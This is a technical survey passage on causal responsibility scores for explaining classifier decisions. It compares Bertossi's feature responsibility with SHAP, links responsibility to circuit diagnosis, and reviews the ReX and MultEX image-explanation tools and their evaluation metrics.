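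### Scoring the entries in a record

The same fraction can score the entries in a table, such as the answers on a loan application. Bertossi defines the responsibility of a feature value as $1/(1+|\Gamma|)$, where $\Gamma$ is the smallest set of other values we can change so that the label stays the same until we also change this one. In his example with the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the first feature's value has responsibility 1 because changing it alone flips the label. Changing the second feature's value flips the label when two others change with it, so its responsibility is 1/3 if no smaller set works.

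The simple score can mislead when features have many values, because there is then more than one way to change each feature. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) describes a feature that gets the full score of 1 because one of its values would switch the label, even though most would not. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, whom a bank has refused a loan. Among millions of past customers, the bank finds one who got the loan and differed from her only in being born in Luxembourg. Her place of birth is then a but-for cause of the refusal, but a poor explanation, since nearly everyone else who differed from her only in birthplace was also refused.

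Their remedy is to average over the values that a feature might take:

$$\mathrm{RESP}(F) = \frac{L(e') - \mathbb{E}[L(e'')]}{1+|\Gamma|}.$$

$L$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. The record $e'$ is Alice's record after the changes in $\Gamma$, which must leave her refused, and $e''$ is $e'$ with a random value for feature $F$. We start with $\Gamma$ empty and enlarge it only until the score can be above 0, then choose the changes of that size that make the score highest. If $F$ has a hundred equally common values and one of them would have got Alice the loan, the score is 0.01.

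Because the calculation stops at the first score above 0, a feature that can flip the label by itself can, oddly, score lower than one that can't. The first scores 0.001 if it flips the label for one value in a thousand, whereas the second scores 0.4 if it flips the label for four values in five once another feature has changed.

Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP with SHAP, a widely used tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. In effect, it reveals an applicant's features to the classifier one at a time and averages the output over the possible values of the features still hidden. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is revealed, over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for this applicant and its average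 output.

The test used public credit data on 10,459 people with 23 features each, and a small two-layer network that flagged 1,020 people in the test set as high risk. For each of them, Bertossi and colleagues listed the top four features by RESP, by SHAP, and by a weight-based method that other researchers had designed for this kind of model. The lists had little in common, with an average overlap (features on both lists divided by features on either) of 0.276 between RESP and the weight-based method, 0.263 between RESP and SHAP, and 0.213 between SHAP and the weight-based method. RESP gave no explanation for 101 people because Bertossi and colleagues allowed at most one other feature to change.

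For one applicant, the weight-reading method ranked two features about late payments highest. Changing either one would not have altered the decision, but raising her external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have, and RESP identified that feature. The comparison with SHAP is harder to interpret because the two scores used different populations. For RESP, the researchers drew each feature independently. They proved that exact SHAP scores are intractable for such a population, so they computed SHAP from the actual rows of data. RESP would have been useless on those rows, because a table rarely contains a second person who matches the applicant in all but a few features. The researchers suspect the difference in populations explains why SHAP never ranked the time since the last credit inquiry first, though it was the most frequent top feature under both other methods.

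### Faulty gates and faulty inputs

Engineers have long faced a similar problem in working out which part of a misbehaving machine to suspect. In consistency-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter proposed in 1987, they describe how each part behaves when it works correctly. If the observed behaviour contradicts the assumption that every part works correctly, a diagnosis is a set of parts for which dropping that assumption removes the contradiction.

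Bertossi's example is a circuit in which an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The AND gate receives 1 and 0, the OR gate also receives a 1 directly, and the output is 0 when it should be 1. A faulty OR gate would explain this output, but a faulty AND gate alone would not, because the direct 1 should be enough to make the OR gate output 1. Bertossi proves that a part is an actual cause with a minimal contingency $\Gamma$ exactly when the part and $\Gamma$ together form a minimal diagnosis. The OR gate therefore has responsibility 1 and the AND gate 0.

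To explain a classifier's label, he reverses the roles by assuming that the gates work, treating the label as the fault, and looking for its causes among the inputs. One of his classifiers returns 1 when $x_1$ is 1 and either $x_2$ is 1 or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1. It labels the input (1, 0, 1, 0) as 0. Changing $x_2$ alone or $x_4$ alone turns the label to 1, so both values have responsibility 1. The other two features already have the values that favour a 1, so they have responsibility 0.

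Methods for one problem can therefore serve the other. Diagnosis programs first look for conflicts, sets of parts that cannot all be healthy, and then for small sets that contain a member of every conflict. Here the only minimal conflict is that $x_2$ and $x_4$ are both 0, and changing either resolves it. However, Bertossi's proof assumes that adding a suspect to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis. This can fail when inputs flip between 0 and 1. For example, changing $x_2$ gives the label 1, but changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together gives 0. Bertossi sketches a modified definition of diagnosis for such cases.

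### Responsibility against the Shapley value

The formula $A \lor (B \land C)$ is true if $A$ is true or if both $B$ and $C$ are. When all three are true, we have to change $A$ and one of the other two to make the formula false. The minimal sets of changes are $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$, so all three variables have responsibility 1/2.

To compute the Shapley values, we start with all three variables false and make them true one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. (This simple version sets hidden variables to false instead of averaging over them.) $A$ makes the formula true in four of the orders, all except the two in which it comes last. $B$ and $C$ each do so in one order, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. $A$ belongs to both of the smallest sets, and $B$ and $C$ to one each, but all three have the same responsibility because it depends only on the size of the smallest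 set.

The two scores can also rank variables in opposite orders. Suppose a proposal passes if at least one of two chairs supports it and either the director or at least three of four ordinary members also support it. Everyone supports it. The chairs can stop it together, so each has responsibility 1/2. The director can stop it only with two of the members, so she has responsibility 1/3.

| | Smallest sets that stop the proposal | Responsibility | Shapley value |
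|---|---|---|---|
| Each chair | 1 pair | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| Director | 6 groups of three | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Each member | 3 groups of three | 1/3 | 0.07 |

The chairs have more responsibility than the director but lower Shapley values. A chair belongs to only one minimal group that can stop the proposal, while the director belongs to six, one for each pair of members. The director and an ordinary member have the same responsibility, although the member belongs to half as many of these groups and has less than a quarter of the director's Shapley value.

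This is a serious objection to using responsibility as a general measure of importance. Responsibility ignores how many contingencies there are, and the later experiments suggest that people notice that number. But the Shapley value divides a fixed total among the variables, so each variable's score falls as more of them share the credit, even if every one is indispensable. In the 100–99 vote, each of the hundred supporters gets 1/100, though any one of them could have reversed the result. Responsibility is better for finding how close a decision came to depending on one entry alone, and the Shapley value is better for sharing out credit. At the time of the 2004 paper, Halpern was working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition of responsibility based on the Shapley value, to separate the 100–99 vote from the 1–0 vote.

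### Networks that compute formulas

When a tool ranks the features of a loan application, there is usually no correct ranking to check it against. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, avoid this problem by training networks to predict whether a logical formula is true, until each network is right on every input. The formula then describes exactly what the network does, so they can compute each variable's responsibility from it.

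If each variable occurs only once in the formula, computing the degrees of responsibility takes two passes. The first works upwards and finds the smallest number of variables that have to change to alter the value of each part of the formula. In $A \lor (B \land C)$ with everything true, one change alters $B \land C$, and two alter the whole formula. The second pass works downwards and finds, for each variable, the smallest number of other variables that have to change before changing that variable alters the formula's value. $A$ needs a change in $B$ or $C$, while $B$ and $C$ each need a change in $A$, so each variable gets $1/(1+1)$. For formulas that repeat variables, the researchers go through the whole truth table, which is feasible only for small formulas.

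They generated ten random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables. One family used only AND and OR. The other also allowed NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. Every network had 12 inputs, some of them irrelevant, and they ran each tool on all possible inputs. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each tool's scores were from the true responsibilities. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

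Their own tool, B-ReX, adapts Chockler and colleagues' method for images. It divides the variables into blocks and marks some as unassigned to see how the output changes. It then gives each block a responsibility based on the smallest set of other blocks that makes the output depend on that block, and repeats the process inside the blocks that matter. Two of its competitors, Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP, estimate Shapley values from the network's outputs alone. The others use the network's gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in each input. The test did not include LIME, another well-known tool, although KernelSHAP builds on its approach.

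The table gives the average divergence for the smallest and largest formulas.

| Tool | AND and OR, 3 variables | AND and OR, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Saliency | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
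| Shapley value sampling | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

B-ReX came closest at every size, though its lead over the best gradient tools shrank as the formulas grew. The researchers attribute the two Shapley tools' poor results to XOR, where making a variable true can change the output in either direction depending on the other variables, so the estimates depend heavily on which combinations the tools sample.

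That can't be the whole explanation, because the Shapley tools also did worse than B-ReX on formulas with only AND and OR. The benchmark treats responsibility as the ground truth, and B-ReX is the only tool tested that tries to estimate it. On $A \lor (B \land C)$, even exact Shapley values would have a divergence of about 0.08 (with base-2 logarithms) from the true responsibilities. The results show that B-ReX approximates responsibility well from outputs alone, but they are not evidence that the other tools misjudge what matters to the network.

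Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also repeated an earlier test by Julian Tritscher and others, which defines the correct explanation differently. The test measures how often a tool's top features exactly match the relevant variables, where a variable is relevant only if it decides the value of its part of the formula. On a plain AND, B-ReX matched 99% of the time and Shapley value sampling 88%. On a formula that joins two XORs with an AND, B-ReX matched 64% of the time, behind Saliency at 77% and DeepLift at 73%.

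## A bus partly hidden by a passer-by: ranking image regions by responsibility

In one photograph that Chockler and colleagues use, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The image classifier ResNet50 labels the picture "bus". Parts of the bus are visible on both sides of the person, so the pixels that matter for the label need not form one connected patch. To find them, the tool ReX scores four large rectangles by responsibility, works down to blocks of a few pixels, and returns a small set of pixels that is enough for the label "bus".

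ReX developed in three stages. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepCover, a tool that ranked pixels with formulas engineers use to find bugs in programs. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) replaced those formulas with the degree of responsibility. The June 2026 version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* revised the theory and the algorithm and compared ReX with eight other tools. ReX's *Background information* also lists versions for three-dimensional brain scans and for Raman spectroscopy, which identifies chemicals by the light they scatter.

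### One switch per pixel

Chockler and colleagues build a separate causal model for each image. For a network $N$ and an image $x$, the model has one variable $V_i$ for each pixel and one output variable $O$. $V_i = 1$ means that pixel $i$ keeps its original colour, and $V_i = 0$ means that a fixed masking value replaces it. $O$ is 1 if the network gives the partly masked image the same label as the original, and 0 if it doesn't. For the bus image, $O$ is 0 for any label other than "bus", such as "minivan" or "fence".

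This depth-2 model is simpler than the one in which a pixel variable can take any colour, because here a pixel is either on or off. The two contexts that matter are $u_1$, where every pixel is on and the picture is the original photograph, and $u_0$, where every pixel is off and the picture is blank.

### Why the blank picture is not a bus

A sufficient explanation is a minimal part of the input that keeps the label when we mask all the rest. In the model, it is a set of pixel variables $S$ such that

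$$(M, u_0) \models [S \leftarrow 1](O = 1),$$

and no smaller set inside $S$ has this property. In words, we start from the blank picture and uncover the pixels in $S$, and the label "bus" comes back. If the network already labels the blank picture "bus", the explanation is the empty set.

Chockler and colleagues prove that $S$ is a sufficient explanation exactly when the masking of the pixels in $S$ is an actual cause of the label's absence in the blank picture. This uses the 2015 definition and assumes that the network gives the blank picture some other label. The proof goes through the three conditions of the definition:

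- AC1 holds because, in the blank picture, the pixels in $S$ are off and the label is missing.
- AC2 asks for a change to $S$ that brings the label back, possibly while we hold some other variables $W$ at their actual values. A switch that is off can only be turned on, so the change has to be uncovering $S$. Uncovering $S$ leaves every other pixel masked whether we hold it or not, so we can take $W$ to be empty.
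- AC3 requires that no smaller set inside $S$ would do, which is the minimality condition for a sufficient explanation.

Formally, then, an explanation of why the network returned "bus" is a cause of its not returning "bus" for a blank picture.

Whether the ears and the tail count as one cause or two depends on the starting picture. In the original photograph of the cat, they are a single joint cause of the label. In the blank picture, masking the ears is one cause of the missing label and masking the tail is another, because uncovering either is enough to produce the label. The ears and the tail therefore count as two separate explanations, which is closer to what most people would say. For a classifier that needs both parts, each part is instead a cause by itself in the original photograph, and only the pair is a sufficient explanation.

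The drawback is that a sufficient explanation describes how the network labels an altered image rather than the one submitted. It can show that the rear tyre is enough for the label "bus", but not that the label depended on the rear tyre, since the rest of the bus might have been enough as well.

As in any depth-2 model, the contingency is empty, so the 2015 definition requires only a minimal change to the input that changes the output. A sufficient explanation is therefore a kind of perturbation counterfactual that starts from the blank picture and can only uncover pixels.

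Sun and colleagues had already used the same definition for DeepCover. Halpern and Pearl require an explanation to be sufficient, minimal and not obvious to the person asking. Sun and colleagues kept these requirements, noting that all but extremely trivial images meet the last one, but left out causal models and contexts. If the theory of causation contributes something further to ReX, it has to be through the scores that guide the search.

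### Why ReX has to approximate

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, so nobody can test every subset. Chockler and colleagues prove that there is probably no clever way around this. Deciding whether a given set of pixels is a sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete. This is easier than the general problem, which is DP-complete, because with no contingency to search for, only the check for minimality remains. (The papers of 2019 and 2021 had described the image problem as DP-complete too.)

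The proof starts from a standard co-NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula $\varphi$ is false under every assignment of true and false to its variables. We build a model with one switch for each variable in $\varphi$, and let $O$ be 1 when either $\varphi$ is true or all the switches are on, but not both. We then ask whether the set of all the switches is a sufficient explanation.

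If $\varphi$ is never true, $O$ is 1 only when every switch is on, so the full set is sufficient and no smaller set is. If $\varphi$ is true with every switch on, $O$ is 0 there, so the full set is not sufficient. If $\varphi$ is true under any other assignment, $O$ is 1 with fewer switches on, so the full set is not minimal. The full set is therefore a sufficient explanation exactly when $\varphi$ is never true, and a fast test for explanations would also be a fast test for whether a formula can be true.

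The result concerns the worst case, and the problem may be easier for real networks. Still, Chockler and colleagues also prove that computing exact responsibility scores in this model is intractable, so ReX approximates both the scores and the explanation.

### Fifteen maskings and two scores

ReX starts by cutting the picture at random into four rectangles, which Chockler and colleagues call superpixels. There are 15 ways to leave at least one rectangle visible, including the original photograph with all four visible. The network therefore has 14 new pictures to label, which it can usually process in a single batch. ReX has to test combinations because the network may need more than one rectangle to label the picture "bus".

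ReX then scores each rectangle. The 2021 paper uses Chockler and Halpern's original formula, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is now the smallest number of other rectangles we have to mask before the label depends on this one. The 2026 paper instead defines sufficient responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains the rectangle, or 0 if no explanation contains it.

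Suppose the label stays the same only if both left quadrants are visible. Masking either one alone changes the label, so $k = 0$ and each scores 1 under the 2021 formula. The smallest sufficient explanation contains both, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2. Now suppose either left quadrant is enough to keep the label. The label depends on one only after we mask the other, so $k = 1$ and each scores 1/2 under the 2021 formula. Each left quadrant is a sufficient explanation by itself, so its sufficient responsibility is 1.

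The table adds two cases with three relevant quadrants, $A$, $B$ and $C$.

| The label survives if these are visible | 2021 score | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | $A$: 1, $B$: 1 | $A$: 1/2, $B$: 1/2 |
| $A$ or $B$ | $A$: 1/2, $B$: 1/2 | $A$: 1, $B$: 1 |
| $A$, or both $B$ and $C$ | all 1/2 | $A$: 1, $B$ and $C$: 1/2 |
| $A$, and either $B$ or $C$ | $A$: 1, $B$ and $C$: 1/2 | all 1/2 |

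Both scores are 1 divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains the quadrant, but they apply this formula in different contexts. For the 2021 score, the size is the number of quadrants we have to mask in the original photograph. For sufficient responsibility, it is the number we have to uncover in the blank one. When $A$ is enough alone and $B$ and $C$ are enough only together, all three have the same 2021 score, but $A$ has the highest sufficient responsibility. When $A$ is indispensable and $B$ and $C$ can replace each other, $A$ has the highest 2021 score, but all three have the same sufficient responsibility. Sufficient responsibility fits ReX's purpose better, since ReX aims to find a small set that is enough for the label, however many other sets would also be enough.

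However, the 2026 paper seems to mix up the two scores. Its pseudocode sets $k$ to the smallest number of masked rectangles in any picture that keeps the label and leaves the given rectangle visible. Taken literally, that gives every rectangle a score of 1, because the original photograph meets the condition with nothing masked. The written description also requires that masking the given rectangle as well changes the label. With that condition, the pseudocode computes the 2021 score, so two left quadrants that are both needed get 1 each. Yet when Chockler and colleagues discuss this case, they give each quadrant 0.5, its sufficient responsibility. They printed the same pseudocode in 2021 and probably did not update it when they changed the definition.

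### From rectangles to a tyre

Next, ReX selects a combination of rectangles that kept the label, by default the one with the smallest area. It cuts each rectangle in the combination into four and repeats the masking and scoring. If the combination has two rectangles and both are needed, ReX cuts up one while leaving the other visible, then does the reverse. The rectangle left visible gains no extra responsibility during that step. ReX stops searching a branch when its rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same score.

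The four quadrants of the first cut may also get equal scores if the important part lies in the middle of the picture. ReX then starts again with a different cut.

Because the result depends on where the cuts fall, ReX repeats the process 20 times by default, with new random cuts each time. (The 2021 version used 50 repetitions.) In each run it divides a rectangle's score evenly among its pixels, then adds up each pixel's shares over all the runs. The map for the bus is crude after one run, and later maps have two peaks, one on each side of the person. By 100 runs the highest peak is around the rear tyre, though a lower one remains on the other side.

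Dividing by area has a large effect on this map. A 9-pixel block with a score of 1/2 adds about 0.056 to each of its pixels, while a 900-pixel block with a score of 1 adds about 0.001, so each pixel in the small block gains fifty times as much despite the lower score. With four rectangles, the 2021 score and sufficient responsibility differ by at most a factor of four, so the confusion about which one ReX computes may not matter much. By default, the search also follows the smallest area that keeps the label, so responsibility affects the search less than the theory suggests. With these settings, ReX is close to a repeated search for small regions that are enough for the label.

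The method also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. This assumption fails if an important pixel sits among unimportant ones. Chockler and colleagues accept that this could happen, especially in images designed to fool a network, but have not seen it in practice. They attribute its absence to the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels in photographs of real things.

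Finally, ReX builds the explanation by starting from the blank picture and uncovering pixels one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, until the network returns the original label. For the bus, the result is a patch around the rear tyre.

This last step is greedy. ReX never removes a pixel it has added, so the set it returns is always sufficient but not always minimal. If the ranking for a photograph of a cat put a paw just ahead of the ears, ReX would return the paw and the ears for the ears-or-tail classifier, although the ears alone are enough. Chockler and colleagues' 2021 claim that no pixel can be removed from these sets without changing the label is wrong for the same reason. Sun and colleagues had already pointed out the problem, but they expected the redundancy to be small and said that people tend to prefer explanations with some redundancy. The published algorithm does not remove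 the redundant pixels, but one could remove most of them by masking each chosen pixel in turn and leaving it masked if the label stays the same, which takes one run of the network per pixel.

The only check against exact answers uses pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, which are small enough for a computer to try every subset. The 2021 version of ReX found an optimal explanation in more than 96% of cases. This is reassuring about the basic approach, but it isn't evidence about photographs with 50,000 pixels, where ReX has far more ways to go wrong.

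### What the search costs

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of times ReX runs the network is at most proportional to

$$2^s \, n \, N,$$

where $s$ is the number of rectangles in each cut, $n$ is the number of pixels and $N$ is the number of repetitions. The factor $2^s$ comes from testing every combination of rectangles, and it is only 16 when $s$ is 4. The factor $n$ covers the worst case, in which the search goes all the way down to single pixels everywhere in the picture. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the size of the picture, whereas trying every subset of pixels would double the cost with each additional pixel.

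For a 224-by-224 picture and 20 repetitions, the formula gives about 16 million maskings, but a typical search needs far fewer. If each cut leaves one rectangle worth pursuing, and the rectangles are of similar size, it takes about seven cuts to get from 50,176 pixels to fewer than 10. That is about 100 maskings per repetition and 2,000 in all. DeepCover happened to use the same number of random maskings for each picture.

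### Comparing ReX with other tools

The evaluation in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* uses two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the picture, while vision transformers cut the picture into squares and relate the squares to one another. The pictures come from four collections. ImageNet is a standard set of labelled photographs. Pascal VOC2012 and ECSSD come with outlines that people have drawn around the main objects. Chockler and colleagues made the fourth, Photobombing, by taking a set of ImageNet pictures and covering part of each with a patch that leaves the network's label unchanged.

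Like ReX, three of the eight tools compared with it need only the network's outputs. LIME divides the picture into segments, masks some of them at random, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. RISE masks the picture at random and scores each pixel by the network's average confidence when that pixel is visible. The third is KernelSHAP. The other five read gradients or internal layers: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, NoiseTunnel and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which ran only on ResNet50. None of the eight returns a sufficient set of pixels, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's last step to each tool's pixel ranking, uncovering pixels from the top down until the network gave the original label again.

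They also report an insertion score. To compute it, one uncovers the pixels in the order of a tool's ranking and tracks the network's confidence in the original label. The score is the area under the resulting curve, divided by the network's confidence for the whole picture. It is high if the first few pixels restore most of the confidence, and it can exceed 1 because a network may be more confident about part of a picture than about all of it. The table gives the averages for ImageNet.

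| Tool | Size, ResNet50 | Size, ViT | Size, ConvNeXt | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ViT | Insertion, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 39.0% | 11.2% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
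| LRP | 27.5% | – | – | 0.60 | – | – |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

ReX has the smallest explanations for all three networks, and the same is true on the other three collections. But ReX is built to reduce the quantity being compared, the size of the region that restores the label when everything else is masked. The other tools rank pixels for other purposes. Their results are also for default settings, and KernelSHAP and RISE would probably have done better with more samples. Even so, Grad-CAM comes strikingly close to ReX on the two convolutional networks, and it needs hardly more than one run of the network. It does badly on the vision transformer, a kind of network it was not designed for.

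The insertion score is less closely tied to ReX's goal, but it also rewards rankings that restore the label quickly on a blank background. ReX leads on ResNet50 for all four collections. On the vision transformer, LIME has the higher insertion score for all four. On ConvNeXt, both LIME and Grad-CAM beat ReX on the Photobombing pictures. (The paper also reports the reverse test, which deletes pixels from the original picture. ReX does not come first there either, and Chockler and colleagues argue that the measure is misleading.)

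A fairer test is whether the chosen pixels are in a sensible place, because ReX does not optimise for that. On the Photobombing pictures with ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lies outside the added patch, compared with 89% for LIME, 88% for RISE and 85% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP's explanations cover two thirds of the picture, apparently with little regard for its content, and 92% of their area is outside the patch. This suggests that the patches cover about 8% of the picture and that pixels chosen at random would also score about 92%. ReX scores higher than that, and the other three score lower, perhaps because the patches tend to lie over or near the object.

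On VOC2012, between 55% and 64% of a ReX explanation falls inside the outline of the object, depending on the network, and no rival method exceeds 37%. On ECSSD, ReX trails Grad-CAM on ResNet50 (62% against 67%) and ConvNeXt (57% against 68%), and trails LIME slightly on the vision transformer. Chockler and colleagues reply that ReX's explanations are smaller, so a similar share inside the outline means fewer pixels outside it. For ResNet50 on ECSSD, the pixels outside the outline make up roughly 1.6% of the picture for ReX and 2.8% for Grad-CAM.

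ReX takes about 4 seconds to produce its map of the picture, the same as LIME, while RISE takes about 10. The last step, uncovering pixels until the label returns, brings the total to about 6 seconds for ReX and about 4 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM produces its map almost instantly, but the map is noisier, so the last step takes longer than it does with ReX.

These results don't show whether the causal score itself helps, because DeepCover is not among the eight rivals. The 2021 work compares the causal tool with DeepCover, which uses the same definition of an explanation and the same greedy last step. On photographs of partly hidden objects, with a network designed for such pictures, the causal tool's explanations covered less than 13% of the pixels on average, compared with 37.8% for DeepCover's. On an early version of the Photobombing pictures, more than 60% of the causal tool's explanations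 avoided the added patch entirely, about 20 percentage points more than for RISE, which came second.

The causal tool did not come first, though, on pictures with nothing in the way. Each test picture had a red panda pasted into it, and a tool succeeded if the overlap between its explanation and the panda was more than half of their combined area. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, reports that DeepCover succeeded on 76.7% of the pictures and the causal tool on 72.3%. The published version puts the causal tool a very close third. So responsibility seems to have helped with objects in several visible pieces but not with whole ones. Even the gain on hidden objects may not come from responsibility, because the causal tool also replaced DeepCover's random maskings with repeated cuts into rectangles.

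### What the size of an explanation measures

The vision transformer needs about five times as much of an ImageNet picture as ResNet50 does to return the original label. This difference is much larger than the one between ReX and Grad-CAM on ResNet50, so the size of a sufficient explanation may depend more on the network than on the tool.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* follows this up by running ReX on 15 networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Transformers do not always need more of the picture. The average sufficient set covers 10% to 16% of it for three large vision transformers, but only 5% to 7% for three transformers of the EVA family. The convolutional networks range from 5% for one ConvNeXt model to 25% for one of the older Inception models. For all 15 networks, the sets are larger on average when the label is wrong. With one ConvNeXt model, they average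 12.2% of the picture for wrong labels and 7.5% for right ones. Networks may also rely on different places. For a photograph of a seashell, most of the sets cluster around the upper part of the shell, but the set for one ResNet model lies in a completely different region.

A small set is not necessarily helpful. ReX only requires that "bus" come out on top, so the network may return that label with very low confidence. A few scattered pixels around a tyre may also mean little to someone who wants to know why the picture counts as a bus. For this reason, the researchers who compared the 15 networks mostly avoid the word "explanation" and treat the sets as a measurement of how much of a picture each network needs.

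## Four explanations of one starfish: several sufficient regions and the effect of masking

Chockler and colleagues test ReX on a photograph of a starfish, among other images. ReX's responsibility map, which scores every pixel, has four separate peaks for this photograph. If we keep a patch of pixels from any one peak and mask the rest of the picture, the network still returns "starfish". This is the ears-or-tail pattern in a real network, with four alternatives instead of two. By default, ReX returns only one sufficient set, so someone who reads only that set doesn't learn about the other three regions.

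### Moving a spotlight over the map

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present MultEX, a tool that extracts several explanations from one ReX map. It works in four steps:

- It places a circle at a random position and shows the network only the pixels inside.
- If the label doesn't come back, it enlarges the circle a few times. If that fails too, it returns the circle to its original size and moves it to a neighbouring position, favouring places with higher average responsibility.
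- Once the circle contains enough for the label, it trims the result with ReX's last step, using only pixels from inside the circle.
- After repeating the search from other random positions, it keeps the largest collection of explanations in which no two overlap by more than a limit chosen by the user.

MultEX measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 0 if the sets share no pixels and 1 if they are identical.

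The limit on overlap is necessary because there can be an enormous number of explanations. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if at least half of the pixels are green, and the picture is entirely green. Every choice of half the pixels is then a sufficient explanation. Even a 10-by-10-pixel picture has about $10^{29}$ of them.

In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the explanations that MultEX finds contain part of the racket. A third is a patch of the player's shorts, which gives the network slightly more confidence in "racket" (0.25) than either of the others (about 0.23). A tool that stopped after one explanation could easily have missed the patch of shorts.

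How often a picture has several explanations depends on what counts as an explanation. The table gives the share of pictures with at least two non-overlapping explanations. All figures are for ResNet50.

| Tool and requirement | ImageNet | VOC2012 | ECSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultEX, label must come first | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| MultEX, label must come first with 90% of the original confidence | 48% | 36% | 45% |
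| SAG, 90% of the original confidence | 30% | 21% | 27% |

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier tool, SAG, which divides the picture into a 7-by-7 grid and looks for minimal combinations of squares that preserve at least 90% of the network's confidence. On the network VGG, between 79% and 87% of ImageNet pictures had only one such combination when combinations could not share squares. The same paper gives an average of 1.6 to 1.9 per picture, which doesn't fit that breakdown. MultEX finds more, partly because it is not tied to a grid. But the biggest difference in the table comes from the confidence requirement, and "nine pictures in ten" holds only if we accept regions where the original label still ranks first but with low confidence.

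Shitole and colleagues also tested whether seeing several explanations helps people. They showed 100 participants pairs of partly hidden pictures and asked which the network would label more confidently. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that accuracy rose from 57% to 86% with SAG's diagrams, while ordinary heat maps, which show a single ranking, made no significant difference. The gain may not come entirely from seeing several explanations, though. The diagrams also show how far the confidence falls when one or two squares are hidden, which is close to what the participants had to predict.

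### The deletion curve

When one image has several explanations, this causes a problem for the deletion curve, a standard test of heat maps. The test masks the pixels of the original picture from the highest-ranked down and tracks the network's confidence in its label. A good ranking should make the confidence fall quickly, so a small area under the curve counts as a good score. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a test of whether the chosen pixels are necessary, and insertion, which uncovers pixels on a blank picture, as a test of whether they are sufficient.

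ReX's map of the starfish has a good insertion score of 0.97 but a poor deletion score of 0.32. Its map of a bison, which has only one peak, gets a deletion score of 0.1. Chockler and colleagues explain the difference by the number of explanations. After we mask one of the starfish's four regions, the network can still use the other three, so its confidence stays high until we have damaged them all. They argue that the usual reading of the deletion score assumes that the picture has only one explanation, or that the tool finds only one and ranks the remaining pixels more or less at random. On this view, the score depends on the network and the picture, and is a weak measure of the explanation's quality.

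Their own results fit this. On ImageNet with ResNet50, GradientSHAP has the best deletion score, 0.10, although 29% of the picture must be uncovered in its order to get the label back. ReX needs 3% and scores 0.34. Even KernelSHAP does better than ReX on deletion, at 0.26. Its insertion score is almost the same, 0.25, and the two scores nearly match on the other two networks as well. A random order would also produce matching scores, because adding a random half of the pixels gives the same kind of picture as deleting a random half. So a ranking hardly better than random can beat ReX on deletion, probably because holes scattered across a picture damage every region at once.

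Deletion can still be a meaningful test of necessity. The goal is to find a small change to the original photograph that removes the label, and for the starfish that change has to damage all four regions. An order that quickly restores the label on a blank picture may not remove it efficiently from the original. The argument is therefore against using deletion to grade sufficient explanations or to compare scores from different pictures.

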